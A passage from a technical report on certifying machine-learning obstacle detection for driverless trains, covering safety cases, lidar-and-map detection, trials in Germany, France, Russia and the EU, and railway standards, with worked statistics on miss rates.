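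To deal with corner cases, which are rare and difficult situations, developers need a way to find them within the ODD, good test results for them, and a detector that reliably recognises unfamiliar scenes in service. Fraunhofer's PROWL is a candidate for this detector. It compares parts of an image with stored features of every kind of object in the ODD. In the keynote's examples, it correctly flags a shopping trolley and a signal box as unfamiliar. The signal box counted as unfamiliar only because it was not on that set-up's list of ODD objects. Such equipment is common beside railway lines, so an incomplete list would cause frequent false warnings. A few successful examples are also not enough to estimate how often PROWL overlooks something.

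Zeller and Schnitzer distinguish the same three kinds of uncertainty as SAFEXPLAIN's researchers. They state that safe.trAIn did not address uncertainty, although the keynote describes uncertainty estimation as partly implemented. Both can be true, because building an estimator is much easier than showing that its estimates are reliable.

**Data drift.** The scenes a train encounters may gradually change, for instance as vegetation grows or people wear different clothes. Zeller and Schnitzer want a monitor that detects both the change and any significant loss of performance in real time. Published methods exist, but nobody applied them to the project's train. The loss of performance is harder to detect than the change, because in service the system has no record of the people it missed. A monitor could compare detectors with one another, but this doesn't help if they all get worse together.

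### The decision to rule out concept drift

Concept drift means that the correct answer for the same input changes, whereas in data drift the inputs change. Zeller and Schnitzer exclude concept drift on the grounds that obstacles will stay much the same and that humans, for example, will not evolve during a train's lifetime.

This argument is convincing for detecting people. New clothes, electric scooters and delivery robots may all confuse a network, but they are new inputs and therefore count as data drift. They can still be dangerous despite the exclusion, because data drift is one of the concerns that the project left open.

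The case is weaker for obstacles in general, because what counts as an obstacle depends partly on rules. An operator may decide that trains should also brake for deer, or widen the strip beside the track in which a person counts as endangered. The same image then requires a different response. Zeller and colleagues list new legislation among the reasons for retraining, and their process includes detecting data drift and concept drift during operation. Two years later, Zeller and Schnitzer excluded concept drift without mentioning that the earlier process had included it.

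Rules don't change unnoticed, however, because someone has to decide to change them. A well-run railway would then check every system that the change affects. An argument about human evolution doesn't cover rule changes, but the exclusion would be sound if the safety case stated this check as an assumption and named a person responsible for triggering it.

### What the assessors found

The testing companies examined an example safety case at the end of the project. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* describes it as largely limited to problems specific to machine learning, so the examination did not cover everything an approval would require. The examination also started late because the missing test data had delayed the safety case.

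The prototype was not good enough for its intended use. It fell short of its functional requirements, especially the required detection range of 600 m. At the braking rate of 0.7 m/s² used earlier, even 600 m would be enough only up to

√(2 × 0.7 × 600) ≈ 29 m/s, or about 104 km/h.

Röhrig also found the tests unconvincing in extent, representativeness and statistical significance. He attributes some of the weaknesses to limited resources and data. This is an important limit on the claim that most concerns have usable methods, because a robustness test on too few or unrepresentative images meets its requirement but provides little evidence of robustness.

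Both companies found a gap in the treatment of tools. Tools matter more in machine learning because they carry out the training. TÜV NORD points out that tool errors causing faults in the product are harder to discover. Users also can't fully check that the tools' output is correct. Many of the tools belong to T3, the railway standards' most critical category, but the project did not examine whether any of them were suitable.

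The partners found a practical way to handle failures that they could not remove. Under EN 50129, one part of the safety case shows that the system works correctly, and the next deals with the effects of faults. A neural network fits neither part well if testers know that it misses people in certain postures and that retraining only moves the problem elsewhere. The partners therefore inserted a "Section 2½" for such uncertainties, especially for dangerous failures that tests had revealed and nobody could fix. An assessor can then look for the corresponding protection, such as a lower speed or a second detector. The section cannot include failures that the tests did not find, and Röhrig stresses that inferring the error rate in service from the error rate in tests remains difficult.

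Both companies still consider the procedure suitable in principle, provided developers carry it out more completely and thoroughly. As project partners, they had helped to shape the procedure, so their approval is not independent. But they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the prototype's faults, so their criticism is more informative than their approval. Röhrig adds that the approach is hard to transfer to other applications because the project tailored it closely to this one.

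### Whether dealing with every concern proves safety

Zeller and Schnitzer object that KI-LOK's evaluation method leaves it unclear whether the resulting safety case is complete. They admit that the same objection applies to their own list. They recommend adding concerns when a particular use reveals them, and compare the list with established ways of identifying hazards, which don't guarantee completeness either. The assessors' findings show that the list is incomplete. Both testing companies regard faults in the training tools as a missing part of the argument, and none of the 22 concerns mentions them.

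A complete list would not be enough either, because no calculation connects the thresholds for labels, robustness or explainability with the share of obstacles the train may miss. A system could meet all its verifiable requirements and still miss 5% of people, five times the project's target, while a network that nobody can explain might miss fewer than 1%. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no estimate of the probability of harm and no general guarantee of safety. They see the method as one part of a larger safety case, where it strengthens confidence in the other parts.

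On this reading, the list of concerns is most useful as a check on the test results. Suppose a detector misses only 0.8% of people in a large test. That figure is misleading if frames from the same video appear in both the training and test data, if annotators overlooked the people who are hardest to see, or if the simulator draws people too clearly. The miss rate still has to come from the tests, but going through the concerns brings up each of these possibilities and helps an assessor decide how far to trust that rate.

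Experts will always have to make part of the judgement, so several researchers have proposed stating the remaining doubt openly. Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), separate doubts about the assumed context, the evidence and the inference from evidence to claim. For the track detector in fog, the context is doubtful if the ODD omits some kinds of fog, and the evidence is doubtful if artificial fog differs from real fog. The inference is doubtful because a high IoU is weak evidence that the detector finds distant track. Each doubt needs a different remedy, and a single score for the test would not show which doubt matters most.

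Yassir Idmessaoud, Didier Dubois and Jérémie Guiochet attach numbers to a GSN tree by means of belief functions. These divide an expert's opinion of a claim into support for it, support against it and a remainder that stays undecided. If a goal requires all the goals beneath it to be true, a simple version of the calculation multiplies their support. Applied to the 21 concerns that safe.trAIn considered relevant, support of 0.95 for each would give

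0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34

for the top goal. With 0.99 for each, the result is 0.81, and it drops to 0.73 if the experts put only 0.9 on the list being complete. The input still comes from expert judgement, and multiplying assumes that the doubts are independent of one another, so these values are no more probabilities of an accident than the thresholds are. They do show how quickly small doubts accumulate in a long argument. For a concern without any demonstration, the support is zero and the whole opinion remains undecided. safe.trAIn had four such concerns, so on this calculation its top goal has no support at all, but there is no support for the opposite conclusion either.

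## Lidar, digital maps and trials on trains

To brake for an object, a train needs to detect that something solid is in its way, but it doesn't need to identify the object. A lidar makes this possible without machine learning, because each reflected laser pulse gives the position of one point on a surface. If enough points lie in the train's path, conventional software can report an obstacle, whether the points come from a person or a sofa. Because this software involves no training, most of the 22 concerns in safe.trAIn's safety argument do not arise for it.

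### From laser points to an obstacle

The software first has to work out where the train is about to pass. On a curve with a radius of 300 m, the track 60 m ahead lies

60² / (2 × 300) = 6 m

to the side of the line straight ahead. An object directly in front of the train may therefore be harmless, while one 6 m to the side is on the rails. The system needs a digital map of the track and the train's exact position on it. The comparison then takes four steps:

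1. The train determines its position and orientation.
2. The software converts each lidar point into map coordinates, using the train's position and the sensor's place on the train.
3. It discards points that belong to structures in the map, such as masts, signals and platforms.
4. It checks whether enough of the remaining points lie in the clearance envelope, which runs along the mapped track like a tube. If so, it reports an obstacle.

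Thomas and Conrad list maps as a way to cross-check ML components, and KI-LOK's safety shield used its known signal positions this way. Here, the lidar and the map are used for detection itself.

The method helps most with objects that nobody thought to include in the training data, such as an e-scooter thrown onto the track or a garden trampoline blown there by a storm. It also detects people under umbrellas or crouching between the rails, as long as they reflect enough laser light.

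Engineers can also test a lidar's coverage in a way that has no equivalent for neural networks. In AutomatedTrain, a German project on driverless trains, engineers wrote a ray-tracing program that places an obstacle of the smallest relevant size at every position in front of the train and calculates whether enough laser beams would hit it. If too few would hit it at some position, the engineers can move or turn a sensor. Unlike neuron coverage, this measure has an obvious connection with missed obstacles. However, it covers only the geometry, and a dark, wet coat may reflect too little light even where plenty of beams hit it.

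### Errors from the position, the map and the weather

The comparison with the map goes wrong if the train's estimate of its own position is wrong. According to Pucks and Schulz (2026) in *Lokalisierungsmethoden für die vollautomatisierte Zugfahrt*, an obstacle on the track can then appear to lie outside the clearance envelope, so the train does not brake, or a mast can appear to stand inside it, so the train brakes unnecessarily.

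In one example from Pucks and Schulz, a train on straight track approaches a curve with a radius of 180 m. An object 50 cm wide, about the width of a person's shoulders, lies straight ahead and just inside the envelope of the curve. They calculate that the error in the train's estimated position along the track must not exceed about 60 cm. On a long straight, the same error would hardly matter, because an object shifted along the track would still be on it.

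No current method of determining a train's position is accurate enough everywhere. The European Train Control System (ETCS), the standard protection system for new lines, measures distance from the last balise. Its specification allows the error to grow by 5% of that distance, so it can reach 50 cm after 10 m and 25 m after 500 m. Satellite positioning can be accurate to centimetres, but it needs a clear view of at least four satellites, and a signal reflected from a house wall can shift the result by several metres. AutomatedTrain's engineers are investigating whether the map can help detect reflected signals. If the map shows that terrain blocks the direct path from a satellite to the train, but the satellite's signal arrives anyway, the signal has probably been reflected and the software can ignore it.

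Pucks and Schulz prefer a third method, in which the train recognises mapped masts, signs and signals with its sensors and calculates its position from them. With lidar, this is accurate to centimetres and works in the dark. But the position depends on the same map, and possibly the same sensor, as obstacle detection, so one fault can affect both.

Testers normally need a second system, ideally ten times as accurate, to prove how accurate a position is. The project is also examining a cheaper test, in which an extra lidar records the surroundings and software overlays the scans after subtracting the train's calculated movement. If the error in the calculated positions varies along the way, masts and trees should look blurred. A constant error would shift the whole picture without blurring it, so the test also needs some points with known coordinates.

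The map can also be wrong. DB InfraGO scans the line from a measuring vehicle and reduces the scan to simple shapes representing about 40 kinds of object. The scanner cannot detect objects behind walls or parked trains, and later building work makes the map out of date. A new equipment cabinet beside the track might then cause every passing train to stop until somebody updates the map. The opposite error is more dangerous, because if the map still contains a signal that workers have removed, the software may discard the laser points from a person standing where it stood.

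A developer could prevent this by never discarding points inside the clearance envelope, where no structure belongs. But then a small position error that makes a mast appear to be inside the envelope would stop the train. Vegetation that has actually grown into the envelope would also stop it, even a twig that a driver would drive through.

Rain, snow and fog also reflect laser light. Jackson and colleagues found that a threshold high enough to ignore snowflakes may also hide a small obstacle. The method also cannot detect damage that leaves the envelope empty, such as a broken rail or a washed-out track bed.

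### A year in the background on the Berlin S-Bahn

Trials in ordinary service can measure how often such errors happen. In July 2024, Siemens Mobility's *Innovative obstacle detection system is being tested for the first time* (2024) announced such a trial on the Berlin S-Bahn, the city's suburban railway. The system combined short- and long-range lidars with an infrared camera and a three-dimensional map from DB InfraGO, accurate to centimetres. One train already had the sensors, and up to ten were to carry them for a year, through all seasons. The system only recorded data, so drivers and passengers would not notice it.

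The partners wanted to learn how rain, fog, snow and dirt affect the sensors and how to avoid false alarms. Siemens Mobility expected the system to be ready afterwards to support drivers as an emergency braking assistant. Combined with other components, it was also meant to allow automated driving at low speed, for instance in depots.

A trial of this kind provides much better evidence about false alarms than about missed obstacles. Suppose ten trains each run 15 hours a day for a year, about 55,000 hours in all. If they recorded no false alarm, the partners could conclude with 95% confidence that false alarms occur at most once every 18,000 hours on average. But at the rough rate of one person hit per 4,000 hours, taken from the data of Lahneche and colleagues, the trains would hit only about 14 people in that time. Even counting people who got away, the trial would probably fall well short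 of the 299 encounters needed to demonstrate a miss rate of at most 1%. The partners would also have to find the misses in the recordings without an alarm to mark them.

The visible results of the Berlin installation are in later projects. Experience from it informed the choice of sensors for AutomatedTrain. In December 2025, the successor project RemODtrAIn planned further tests of obstacle detection in daily service on the Berlin S-Bahn, so the partners evidently still saw a need for such tests after the trial year.

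### AutomatedTrain keeps machine learning out of the braking decision

AutomatedTrain ran from July 2023 to September 2026 with nine partners, coordinated by DB InfraGO. It dealt with the short runs that empty trains make from the siding to their first station and back from their last. Drivers make these runs on sight today, slowly enough to stop short of anything in the way. The partners limited the speed to 40 km/h, from which a train needs about 88 m to stop at the braking rate used earlier.

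The partners divided the area in front of the train into zones, each with its own response.

| Where the object is | Response | Required integrity |
|---|---|---|
| On the track, within emergency braking distance | Horn, emergency brake, report to control centre | SIL 1 |
| A person beside the track, moving towards it | Horn, service brake, report | Basic integrity |
| On the track, further away | Horn, service brake, report | Not safety-relevant |
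| Unauthorised people beside the track or far off | Report only | Not safety-relevant |

In the third row, which concerns people on the track, only the nearest stretch of track needs SIL 1. If the system misses someone at long range, it can still detect them as the train comes closer, and the emergency brake can still stop the train in time. This works as long as the system can detect the person at the edge of that nearest stretch. It does not help against a blind spot that persists at every distance.

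According to *AutomatedTrain* (2025), a summary by the German railway's digitalisation programme, Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the partners planned no safety-relevant function based on machine learning. The train reacts in the same way to every object on the track, so the software doesn't need to classify it. The software treats anything of roughly human size that moves clearly towards the rails as a person approaching the track, and the railway accepts that the train may also brake for a large animal. Neural networks may still perform tasks that are not safety-relevant, such as recognising high-visibility vests to distinguish staff from trespassers. If a network makes a mistake in such a task, the control centre receives a wrong report, but the train still brakes.

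The partners also simplified approval by having a central processing unit apply the emergency brake directly through the vehicle's controls, bypassing the on-board ETCS equipment. ETCS is developed to SIL 4, and any major change to it requires a long and expensive approval. The direct connection also shortens the reaction time.

### What the train did in September 2026

The partners presented the result on 8 September 2026 at a Havelland Railway site in Berlin-Spandau, according to Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026). Siemens had converted a Mireo, one of its regional trains. Siemens Mobility's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* describes how the train receives a command, prepares itself, runs its self-tests and travels without a driver from the depot to its starting station, detecting obstacles and reacting to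 them on the way. The organisers placed obstacles in its path, according to finanzen.at's *Automated Train* (2026).

Digitale Schiene Deutschland's project handbook, *AutomatedTrain* (2026), places the complete driverless run at Siemens' test centre in Wegberg-Wildenrath, where the "first station" is a platform on the site. On the public network, a Stuttgart S-Bahn train tested obstacle detection only in shadow mode, so the software did not brake the train. The two trains had almost the same hardware, but Siemens and Bosch Engineering each developed their own software. Within the project, the software that braked a train was therefore not tested in ordinary traffic. Marc Ludwig, who heads Siemens Mobility's rail infrastructure business, said the project showed that "fully automated driving in open rail systems is feasible", which goes further than these runs.

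Several difficult situations were outside the test:

- There were no passengers on board and no level crossings on the route.
- The obstacle detection did not have to prevent collisions with other trains, because the partners assumed that ETCS does this.
- After stopping for an obstacle, the train could not continue by itself. The control centre had to release it, because something might be lying under the coupler, where no sensor can see it.

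The partners aimed to show technical feasibility and had decided beforehand that the new functions would not become part of a vehicle approval during the project. TÜV SÜD assessed the work, but Digitale Schiene Deutschland mentions this assessment in connection with the system architecture and requirements, which correspond to the first five phases of EN 50126. Even a favourable assessment of a specification does not show how often the finished train fails to detect people. Siemens Mobility's announcement gives no figures for runs, detection distances or false alarms, and it describes the project as groundwork for later approval. Johannes Steiniger, parliamentary state secretary at the economics ministry, likewise spoke of research into how such trains can be deployed in the future.

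The ministry gave the project about €42.6 million. Railway-News' *Deutsche Bahn and Industry Trial Fully Automated Trains* reports this sum from the initial funding decision. Siemens Mobility and the handbook give the same figure, though the handbook also rounds it to €42 million. *41,5 Millionen Euro für fahrerlose Züge* gives €41.5 million, but it is a paid advertisement for Rail Vision, which was not involved in the project.

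### Why RemODtrAIn starts in the depot

Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn's *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations* (2025) introduces RemODtrAIn, a project with 12 partners and €17 million from the economics ministry. An operator at the depot in Cologne-Nippes is to control an ICE 4, a long-distance train, remotely over a public 5G network. The partners will test the radio link with a regional train in the Ore Mountains and the obstacle detection on the Berlin S-Bahn. Testing and validation on the vehicles are due in 2028.

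Machine learning appears again here, as a "support system", which suggests that it assists the remote operator and does not replace them. A missed detection would then be less serious than on a train that nobody is watching. But the operator sees the track through cameras, so darkness or a dirty lens may affect both the person and the software.

The partners say they are starting with depots because drivers are scarce and moving empty trains takes up time that drivers could spend on passenger services. Jasmin Bigdon, Deutsche Bahn's chief technical officer, wants a pragmatic solution that brings noticeable improvements quickly. The announcement does not state a speed limit, but the geometry of obstacle detection strongly favors low speed.

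| Speed | Stopping distance | Angle between laser points 30 cm apart | Orientation error that shifts an object by 25 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 88 m | 0.19° | 0.16° |
| 80 km/h | 353 m | 0.05° | 0.04° |
| 120 km/h | 794 m | 0.02° | 0.02° |

The distances assume braking at 0.7 m/s² without delay. The stopping distance grows ninefold from 40 to 120 km/h, so about 1/81 as many laser points hit the same object at the longer distance. The orientation must also be nine times as accurate. An error of 0.29° shifts an object by 25 cm at 50 m, which is half the width of a person's shoulders. At 794 m, it shifts the object by 4 m, roughly the distance to the neighbouring track. With that error, a lidar with enough range would still not be enough to determine whether a person is in the train's way.

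Remote control also becomes harder at higher speeds, because the train travels further while the video and the command are in transit. A depot is small enough for people to label its map by hand, but labelling a whole network that way would take too long.

The disadvantage of depots is that people are on or near the tracks more often than on the open line. If, for illustration, a train met someone in its path once in 100 hours, its perception system could fail to detect at most one person in 1,000 and still meet the SIL 1 rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. To demonstrate this, testers would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a missed detection, which they could stage at low speed on a closed site much more easily than on a main line.

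Simulation could reduce the effort. According to *RemODtrAIn project launch*, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) will validate the object recognition virtually with realistic radar models. The researchers want to compare the simulation with real data to find out whether it is suitable for this purpose.

### A model of the normal tunnel

A Russian system for driverless metro trains also compares the scene with the track's normal surroundings, but it uses machine learning as well. According to the magazine Профиль, which cites the regional government of Sakhalin, an island in Russia's far east, and its centre for artificial intelligence, the developers built a mathematical model of a normal tunnel. The model includes the walls, vault and rails, the outline of the train and the physics of the lidar. The system treats any deviation from this model as a possible obstacle, and machine learning refines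 the decision in difficult or disputed cases.

A tunnel suits this approach because nearly every laser beam should hit a wall at a predictable distance, whereas beams on an open line may meet nothing. Dust, steam and drainage fittings are the main sources of false alarms. Using machine learning in the doubtful cases is risky, because a learned part that can dismiss a deviation as harmless can also dismiss a person, as KI-LOK's checker dismissed real stop signals. The learned part would then be safety-relevant, and an assessor would have to examine it as such. AutomatedTrain avoids this by braking for everything solid on the track, which is easier to accept for an empty train in a siding than for a full metro train.

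The developers claim to have reduced false emergency stops from 10.3 to 1.8 per kilometre on sections of a new metro line. This is a large improvement, but a train would still make 18 false stops on a 10 km line, or 72 an hour at an average speed of 40 km/h. That is about 2,000 times the rate of one in 28 hours in the earlier example.

They also report that the system detected a real person at 55.5 m in "practically 100%" of cases, namely in 58 of 60 frames. The observed miss rate is 3.3%, but the true rate p could be much higher. To find the highest value compatible with the result at 95% confidence, one looks for the p at which a detector would miss two frames or fewer only 5% of the time:

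(1 − p)⁶⁰ + 60p(1 − p)⁵⁹ + 1,770p²(1 − p)⁵⁸ = 0.05, so p ≈ 10%.

A much better detector could have produced the same result, since one that misses 1% of frames has a 12% chance of missing two or more out of 60. So the test can hardly distinguish a miss rate of 1% from one of 10%.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the frames are independent. The developers say that processing takes 56 to 70 milliseconds per frame and that 100 would have been enough, which suggests that the lidar delivers about ten frames a second. Sixty frames would then cover six seconds. If they all show the same person in the same place, the test contains only one encounter, and one success is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95%.

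The detection distance also limits the train's speed. A train that detects a person at 55.5 m can stop in time from about 32 km/h at the braking rate of 0.7 m/s², or from about 42 km/h at 1.2 m/s², which a metro train might reach in an emergency.

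## Where the funded projects and the standards stand

Most of the proposals so far come from publicly funded research. None of the projects behind them appears to have submitted an ML obstacle detector for approval.

| Project | Funder, dates and public budget | Main output and follow-up | Submission for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertML | German research ministry; 2022 to 2025 | Procedure for using micro-ODDs in a safety argument | None reported |
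| HiDyVe | German economics ministry | Contribution to the hazard-rate calculation for redundant cameras | None reported |
| KI-LOK | German economics ministry; April 2021 to September 2024 | Signal checker and formal model of a shunting yard; other objects remain future work | None reported |
| SAFEXPLAIN | EU; October 2022 to September 2025 | Safety patterns and middleware for deep learning | None reported |
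| safe.trAIn | German economics ministry and EU; January 2022 to March 2025; about €23 million | Example safety case and two specifications, intended for a European committee | None; testing companies examined the example |
| AutomatedTrain | German economics ministry; July 2023 to September 2026; €42.6 million | Driverless run on a test site without ML in the braking decision; RemODtrAIn follows | None; the partners ruled it out beforehand |
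| RemODtrAIn | German economics ministry; tests due in 2028; €17 million | Remote control in depots, with ML in support (planned) | Too early |
| French autonomous train programme | SNCF and partners; from 2018 | Freight and regional prototypes; later work on light trains | None reported |
| R2DATO | Europe's Rail; December 2022 to May 2026 | Data set, safety analyses and demonstrators; a second wave of projects is planned | None reported |

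Sources disagree on what the €23 million reported for safe.trAIn covers. RAILTARGET gives it as the total budget, while Fraunhofer IKS gives it as the ministry's funding. The total budget is more plausible, because the ministry usually pays only part of a company's research costs.

A research consortium has little reason to apply for approval. Authorities approve whole vehicles, so someone has to offer a vehicle for service and take responsibility for its maintenance and for every later version of its software. In 2023, Roßbach and Leuschel hoped that KI-LOK's methods would help with verification under ANSI/UL 4600, but considered full certification out of reach. The safe.trAIn partners wanted to bring products to market, but in February 2025, a month before their project ended, their chart of railway automation still carried the label "No product available today – R&D" (safe.trAIn, 2025).

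### What the French trials achieved

The state railway SNCF launched its autonomous train programme in 2018 with two consortia, one for freight and one for regional passenger trains. The freight consortium produced the first result. According to Railway Technology, a Prima BB 27000 locomotive accelerated and braked automatically between Longwy and Longuyon under the European signalling system ERTMS. A driver supervised the run, so it corresponds roughly to GoA 2. The run tested whether software can drive a heavy locomotive smoothly and obey the signalling, but the driver still had to watch for obstacles.

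The regional consortium worked more directly on perception. Global Railway Review's *France's autonomous regional train prototype begins operation testing* (2021) describes a Regio 2N train that Alstom fitted with cameras, radars and lidars at its Crespin site. METRO Magazine's *Autonomous Train to Operate in France* (2021) adds that the partners planned two years of tests between Aulnoye and Busigny, and that the sensors were meant to collect data. Both reports cover the start of the test programme and give no detection rates.

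SNCF's later plans concern easier settings. Its *Innovation Report 2023* (2024) presents light trains and autonomous rail-road shuttles for rural areas. SNCF's project index (2025) lists MARS LGV, on autonomous reconnaissance vehicles for high-speed lines, and MASIPRO, on autonomous transport on a dedicated route. Reconnaissance vehicles check a line before the first passenger train of the day. They carry no passengers, so a false alarm has minor consequences, and French high-speed lines are fenced, so people are rarely on the track. A dedicated route also reduces encounters, and a light train usually runs more slowly than a regional express. These conditions make the required miss rate or detection distance easier to achieve.

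For TELLi, one of the light-train projects, GTS France (formerly Thales's railway signalling business) recorded images from the front and rear of a train in Nouvelle-Aquitaine between June 2024 and January 2025, according to SNCF's *Trialling solutions for the innovative TELLi light train*. The images show people on platforms, at level crossings and beside the track, and the company uses them to develop short- and long-range obstacle detection. It may keep them until the project ends on 31 December 2026.

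This time limit protects the people in the images, but it conflicts with the needs of a safety case. A train stays in service for decades. If a developer retrains the network in 2030, the most informative test would be to run the old and new versions on the same images. A developer who has deleted the images can't run that test, and an investigator can't check the original test results.

Public funding for such work continues. SNCF's *2026 Innovation report* (2026) states that CORIFER, a state-backed programme, provides more than €245 million for French railway innovation through its 2021 and 2023 calls, of which SNCF receives €45 million. The total covers all kinds of railway innovation, so it is a poor measure of funding for driverless trains.

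### The three levels of Tonk and colleagues

The programme also produced a method for organising the safety argument, which Tonk and colleagues developed in 2023 at Railenium, a railway research institute in the consortium. As Thomas and Conrad summarise it, the method assigns safety activities and technical measures to three levels: the whole train, the ML-enabled systems such as perception, and the ML software component. Thomas and Conrad's own division has only the lower two. The whole-train level matters because an authority grants approval at that level.

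An example with figures from earlier sections shows how the levels depend on one another. Suppose the risk analysis for the whole train allows a hazard rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the limit for SIL 1, and the train meets a person on the track once in 4,000 hours. The perception system may then miss

10⁻⁵ × 4,000 = 4%

of these people. At the next level, the developer combines a neural network with a conventional lidar program that misses 30%. If the two fail independently, the network may miss up to 13%, because 0.13 × 0.30 = 3.9%. At the component level, a tester then needs 22 error-free samples to demonstrate 13% with 95% confidence, compared with 74 to demonstrate 4%.

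The requirement on the network is easier to meet only because the developer now has to show, at the system level, that the network and the lidar program miss independently. If tests show that the network misses 20%, the combined miss rate rises to 6% and the developer has to return to the system level. There, the team could improve the lidar program or reduce the number of encounters by restricting the train to fenced lines. A developer who worked only on the component would see no option except to keep training the network.

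Tonk, Boussif and El-Koursi (2025), in *Towards applying STPA to autonomous railway systems*, have since worked on the top level. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method of hazard analysis from Nancy Leveson, who also ran the multi-version software experiment. It treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts draw a diagram of everything that issues commands or receives feedback, and then ask of each command how it could be dangerous. For the command "apply the emergency brake", the answers include:

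- The system does not give the command although a person is on the track.
- It gives the command without reason and standing passengers fall.
- It gives the command too late.
- It withdraws the command too early, for example because the detector loses sight of the person as the train approaches.

A miss rate directly covers only the first of these. Tonk and colleagues built their diagram for GoA 2, where the driver is still one of the controllers. Such a diagram is a useful starting point for driverless operation because it shows what information reaches the driver and which commands depend on it. Driverless operation needs a replacement for all of these links.

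Other researchers from the same group, Chelouati, Boussif and colleagues (2023), propose a framework for presenting the safety argument for autonomous trains in *Graphical safety assurance case using Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*. safe.trAIn also used this notation. ESTAS, a laboratory at Gustave Eiffel University, describes its role in the French passenger and freight projects in *System approach to safety*. It calls for a safety case that describes the vehicle in its operating environment and compares the evidence with safety targets. The French work therefore provides a structure for the safety case, while the German projects provide more of the detailed evidence that would go into it.

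### R2DATO and its perception work

Europe's Rail, the EU's partnership with the railway industry for research, financed R2DATO as one of its large "flagship" projects. The partnership's *TE06 Enabler 6* gives the target for perception as technology readiness level 5 to 6, supported by "virtual certification". The scale runs from 1, a basic idea, to 9, a system proven in operation. At levels 5 and 6, a prototype works in a realistic environment, so meeting the target would still have left perception well short of a product. Virtual certification depends on simulation, so the gap between synthetic and real images, which safe.trAIn could not close, limits its value.

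The work started with use cases. Europe's Rail's *Documentation of use cases for Perception system* (2025) explains that designing an architecture for an autonomous train in an earlier project, X2Rail-4, had shown the need for a closer analysis of railway operation. R2DATO's experts therefore described situations such as an unplanned obstacle. Starting with use cases is sensible because their conditions determine which images a developer needs.

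A "data factory" was to supply these images. Europe's Rail's *FP2 R2DATO Mid Term Event Poster* (2025) says it was meant to support both the training and the certification of AI. Europe's Rail's *Complete Data Annotation* (2025) identifies the lack of representative, standardised data as a constraint on perception, and Europe's Rail's *Release of the Open Data Set* (2026) still found no open railway data that adequately cover rare, safety-critical events. R2DATO's own open data set is meant to help, but the report on it dates from 11 June 2026, eleven days after the project's official end, so most independent comparisons of detectors on these data are still to come.

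Developers can train on any image they can download, so for certification an assessor would need a separate test set that no developer has seen. Such a set gradually becomes less useful as a test, because a developer who submits repeated versions learns a little about the images from each result.

R2DATO divided its safety analysis among four work packages. Europe's Rail's *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) covers the module that drives the train, the module that carries out the mission and a data repository. Three other work packages were responsible for perception, automated functions and remote driving. The report extends the list of hazards from X2Rail-4 and derives safety requirements from it. These requirements must then be added to the system specification, but the team did not know whether anyone had planned or allocated resources for this.

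The division can leave gaps between modules. Suppose the perception team assumes that the train brakes as soon as the perception module reports a person, while the driving team's module waits one second for confirmation. Each team's analysis is correct under its own assumption, but at 120 km/h the train travels another 33 m before it brakes. Engineers would notice this contradiction in a common specification, so the lack of a plan for updating that specification affects safety.

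Several demonstrators combined the modules. Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) describes a Dutch trial with a converted suburban train. The train used stereo cameras and lidar to look for signals and obstacles, and a collision avoidance system combined their results with information from train protection and control. Another function gave the train a valid position as soon as it started up. If the conditions for driverless operation were no longer met, staff in Utrecht could drive the train remotely. Europe's Rail also reports that a second demonstrator, with perception as one of its components, tested GoA 3 and GoA 4 functions on a regional line in Czechia.

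Remote driving has not yet saved any staff. According to Europe's Rail's *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving* (2026), a second driver still had to be on the train because the experiments were limited in scope. A commercially useful version would need a safe voice connection, a way to start the mission remotely and standard interfaces to the train's equipment, including perception. For freight, Europe's Rail mainly sees remote driving as a fallback for autonomous trains.

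R2DATO has ended, and its results are meant to feed into a second wave of flagship projects. Europe's Rail wants these projects to reach higher readiness levels and prepare deployment. According to Global Railway Review, the call for them offers €148.2 million in EU funding for projects worth about €245 million. Train automation is one of several topics in the call, and DevelopmentAid's *Digital & Automatic Up to Automated Train Operations* describes it. Applications closed on 11 February 2026.

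### The railway standards

EN 50716 still offers ML developers little help beyond the warnings in its Annex C. Thomas and Conrad note that there is no guidance on when and within what limits AI may be used, or on how to certify it. The guidance in CENELEC's 2026 draft amendment would help developers know what to discuss with the assessor, but they would still have to justify the use of ML case by case.

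Neither CENELEC nor the international body IEC appears to have published a separate standard for AI in railways. The nearest candidates are the two specifications from safe.trAIn: DIN DKE SPEC 99002 (March 2025), which defines terms, and DIN DKE SPEC 99004 (May 2025), which deals with the ODD. DIN, the German standards institute, led the project's work on them and plans to present both to CLC/TC 9X, CENELEC's committee for electrical and electronic railway equipment.

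DIN's *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (2025) combines a vocabulary with a procedure. The vocabulary sorts operating conditions into three groups:

- scenery, which would include a tunnel or a level crossing
- environmental conditions, such as fog
- dynamic elements, such as people and other trains

The procedure covers the ODD throughout a system's life, from the operational concept to monitoring in service. Three early phases (system definition, risk analysis and system requirements) have the same names as phases of EN 50126, so engineers can develop the ODD alongside the documents they already write. Later phases cover the balance of the data, the testing strategy and monitoring. DIN works through obstacle detection, visual inspection in maintenance, and remote driving as examples. The remote driving example concentrates on sound, one of the things a driver notices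 that a camera doesn't capture.

The specification could make micro-ODDs easier to compare. If two manufacturers divide fog into the same classes, an assessor can see whether one tested a class that the other left out. The risk analysis, rather than the specification, still determines how many people the system may miss in each class.

Its formal status is also limited. DIN's *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* lists it under the PAS procedure, which lets a working group publish a document without the broad consensus and public consultation required for a full standard. DIN SPEC 91516, on driver performance, belongs to the same family of documents. An assessor may accept such a specification but does not have to.

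The French safety authority has described how such an ODD could become binding. Authorities already approve a train for an "area of use", which lists the networks the train is compatible with. Boucault and colleagues suggest adding the conditions an ML system needs, such as maximum speed, light and weather. The developer would have to guarantee that the train is never used outside them. An ODD entry such as "fog with at least 300 m visibility" would then restrict the operator as well as guide the tests.

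### What other sectors could lend

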